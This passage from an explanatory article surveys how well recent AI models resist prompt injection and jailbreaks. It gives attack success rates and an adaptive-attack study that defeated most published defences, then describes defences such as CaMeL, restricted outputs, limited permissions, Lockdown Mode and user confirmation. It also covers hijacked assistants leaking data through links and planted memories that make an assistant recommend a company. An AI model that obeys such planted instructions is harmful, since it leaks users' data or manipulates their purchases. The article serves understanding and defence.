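Newer models resist attacks much better, but attacks hidden in outside material remain harder to stop than those typed into the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports rates for both kinds of attack on GPT-5.6 Sol. Bao (2026), in Wallstreetcn's *GPT-6 Shows Stronger Resistance to Jailbreak Attacks*, gives the scores for two GPT-6 models released to ChatGPT users in October. VentureBeat reports results Anthropic published in February for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, when the model operated a computer through the screen.

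| Model | Type of attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen use, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen use, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extra safeguards | Screen use, up to 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Indirect | 4.20% |

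The two companies used different tests, so the table cannot show whose models are safer. Results also depend heavily on the setting, as attacks on the same Claude model had a 0% success rate in a coding test. An attacker who can keep trying has far better odds than the single-attempt rate of 17.8% implies, with a success rate of 78.6% over 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed, so the lower figure suggests that some of the test scenarios resisted repeated attacks.

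OpenAI's tests also favour the defence somewhat, because the same method supplied the attacks for both training and testing. The retraining experiment on the Hotmail filters had the same fault. OpenAI did test GPT-Red in scenarios kept out of training, but an attacker with a different method might do better.

In October 2025 Milad Nasr, who also led the Magika study, and colleagues from several AI companies and universities tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). By adapting the attack to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. A year later the security company PromptArmor published *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark based on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, which reports successful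 attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures also show that some get through.

### Separation, permissions and confirmation

Some companies use a second program, similar to a spam filter, to classify incoming text as harmless or malicious before the agent reads it. OpenAI says such programs usually miss fully developed attacks. A message that asks an assistant to send a form to the personnel department may be legitimate or fraudulent, and the wording alone may not reveal which.

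A stricter defence keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented a system called CaMeL, which works as follows:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out.
2. A second model extracts facts from emails or web pages, such as an address, but cannot use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each fact came from, and blocks actions that break set rules. For example, it can refuse to send a private file to an address that came from an unknown sender's email.

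A planted instruction can still make the second model extract the wrong address, but it cannot add a new step to the program. In a standard test for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, while an unprotected system completed 84%. CaMeL suits tasks that the first model can plan in advance. A request such as "do whatever this email asks" is harder, because the plan has to come from the untrusted text.

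OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends a simpler version for developers, in which one step can pass only fixed kinds of answer to the next. If a step that reads customer emails can output only "refund", "complaint" or "other", an attacker can cause a wrong choice but cannot pass a new instruction to the next step.

Limiting permissions reduces the damage when the model makes a mistake. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker, who will sometimes believe a dishonest customer but cannot refund more than a set amount. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection*, reports a stricter option for the few users who may need it. When OpenAI first announced Lockdown Mode, it restricted web browsing to stored copies of pages so that a hijacked assistant could not send data out by opening a link, which also meant that users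 lost access to live information.

Other safeguards involve the user. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside website, a mechanism called Safe Url either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Dots have a separate check before they act, and users can set their own rules. Confirmation works best when requests are rare, because people who see dozens a day may start approving them without reading. Frequent requests also remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

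Limiting an assistant's permissions or requiring the user to confirm its actions would not stop the practice that Microsoft found, in which a planted memory leads an assistant to recommend a company. The assistant sends no private data and spends no money. The user reads the recommendation, believes it and makes the purchase.
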